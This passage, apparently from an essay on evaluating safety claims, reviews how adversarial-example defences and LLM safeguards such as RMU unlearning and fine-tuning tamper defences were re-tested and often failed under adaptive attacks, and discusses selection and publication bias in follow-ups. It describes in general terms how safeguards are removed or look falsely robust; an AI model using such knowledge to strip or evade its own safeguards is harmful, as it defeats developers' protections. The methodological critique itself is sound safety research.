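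RMU had produced a similar illusion by disrupting the activations that probes and automated attacks rely on. In both fields, follow-up studies often reproduced the original scores. One defence encoded pixel values in a new way and kept 80% accuracy under its developers' attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Without the new encoding, the established training method that the defence built on kept about 50%. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over the full range of random changes and reduced accuracy to zero.

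The other two defences held. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy in the re-test, the second against smaller changes to the image. The second defence's developers had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16%, so the re-test barely changed the result. Publishing code made the methods easier to check, but it did not distinguish the claims that held from those that failed. Four of the nine papers had released complete code, and three of those four methods failed.

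Athalye and colleagues gave three main recommendations:

- State exactly what the attacker knows and can do.
- Make a claim specific enough to test, such as a stated accuracy for a stated size of change.
- Test against adaptive attacks, which somebody designs for the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works.

They also suggested combining attacks image by image:

worst-case accuracy = average over images of (lowest result under any attack),

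where a result is 1 if the classifier still gets the image right and 0 if it does not. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 and 2, and another on images 3 and 4. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but every image is vulnerable to one of them, so the worst-case accuracy is zero.

Athalye and colleagues advise against artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. This advice is difficult to apply to fine-tuning, because a claim of durability against fine-tuning needs a budget. That budget should reflect a real attacker's resources rather than the number of steps at which the developer stopped testing.

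The paper also listed five warning signs of useless gradients, such as random changes finding errors that a gradient-based attack had missed, but warned that they might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reported that other researchers had begun to use the five signs as a sufficient test anyway. A defence could pass the checklist and still appear robust because its gradients were useless.

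Language model developers had not fully learned from this history by 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that fine-tuning defenses for these models are vulnerable to simple attacks.

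### Which claims get a follow-up

The comparison covers only claims that somebody chose to re-test, and these are unlikely to be typical. Well-known methods with public code attract more critics than obscure ones. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared collection of attacks and tests, mentions dozens of defences against tampering proposed over the past several years, but the table contains only two. The table therefore cannot give a failure rate for safety methods in general.

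Publication adds another bias. If researchers re-test 100 claims and 30 fail, but they publish 90% of the failures and only 30% of the confirmations, readers will see 27 failures and 21 confirmations. Failures would then make up 56% of the published follow-ups, although only 30% of the claims failed.

The bias can also favour success. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their study of SAE probes, they knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, and they were surprised there were so few. Disappointing results may have gone unpublished while enthusiasm was high, and become easier to publish after the first prominent reversals.

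Testing every method that meets a fixed rule reduces this problem. Athalye and colleagues did this for one conference and found that seven of the nine defences they tested failed. If those nine were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for the share that fails would run from 40% to 97%. The estimate doesn't cover defences with mathematical guarantees or those that claim to resist only weaker attackers, because they left out two of the first kind and one of the second. A shared set of attacks like TamperBench could provide similar totals for language models if researchers ran it on every new defence, including those that nobody suspects of being weak.

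Hindsight also affects the table, because anyone who fills it in already knows the verdicts. With seven features and fourteen claims, one feature could match the verdicts by chance. The form of the claim fits them best, but nobody predicted that in advance. Researchers could test it by recording the form and evaluation features of a new set of claims before re-testing them all, then comparing the verdicts with predictions based on those records.
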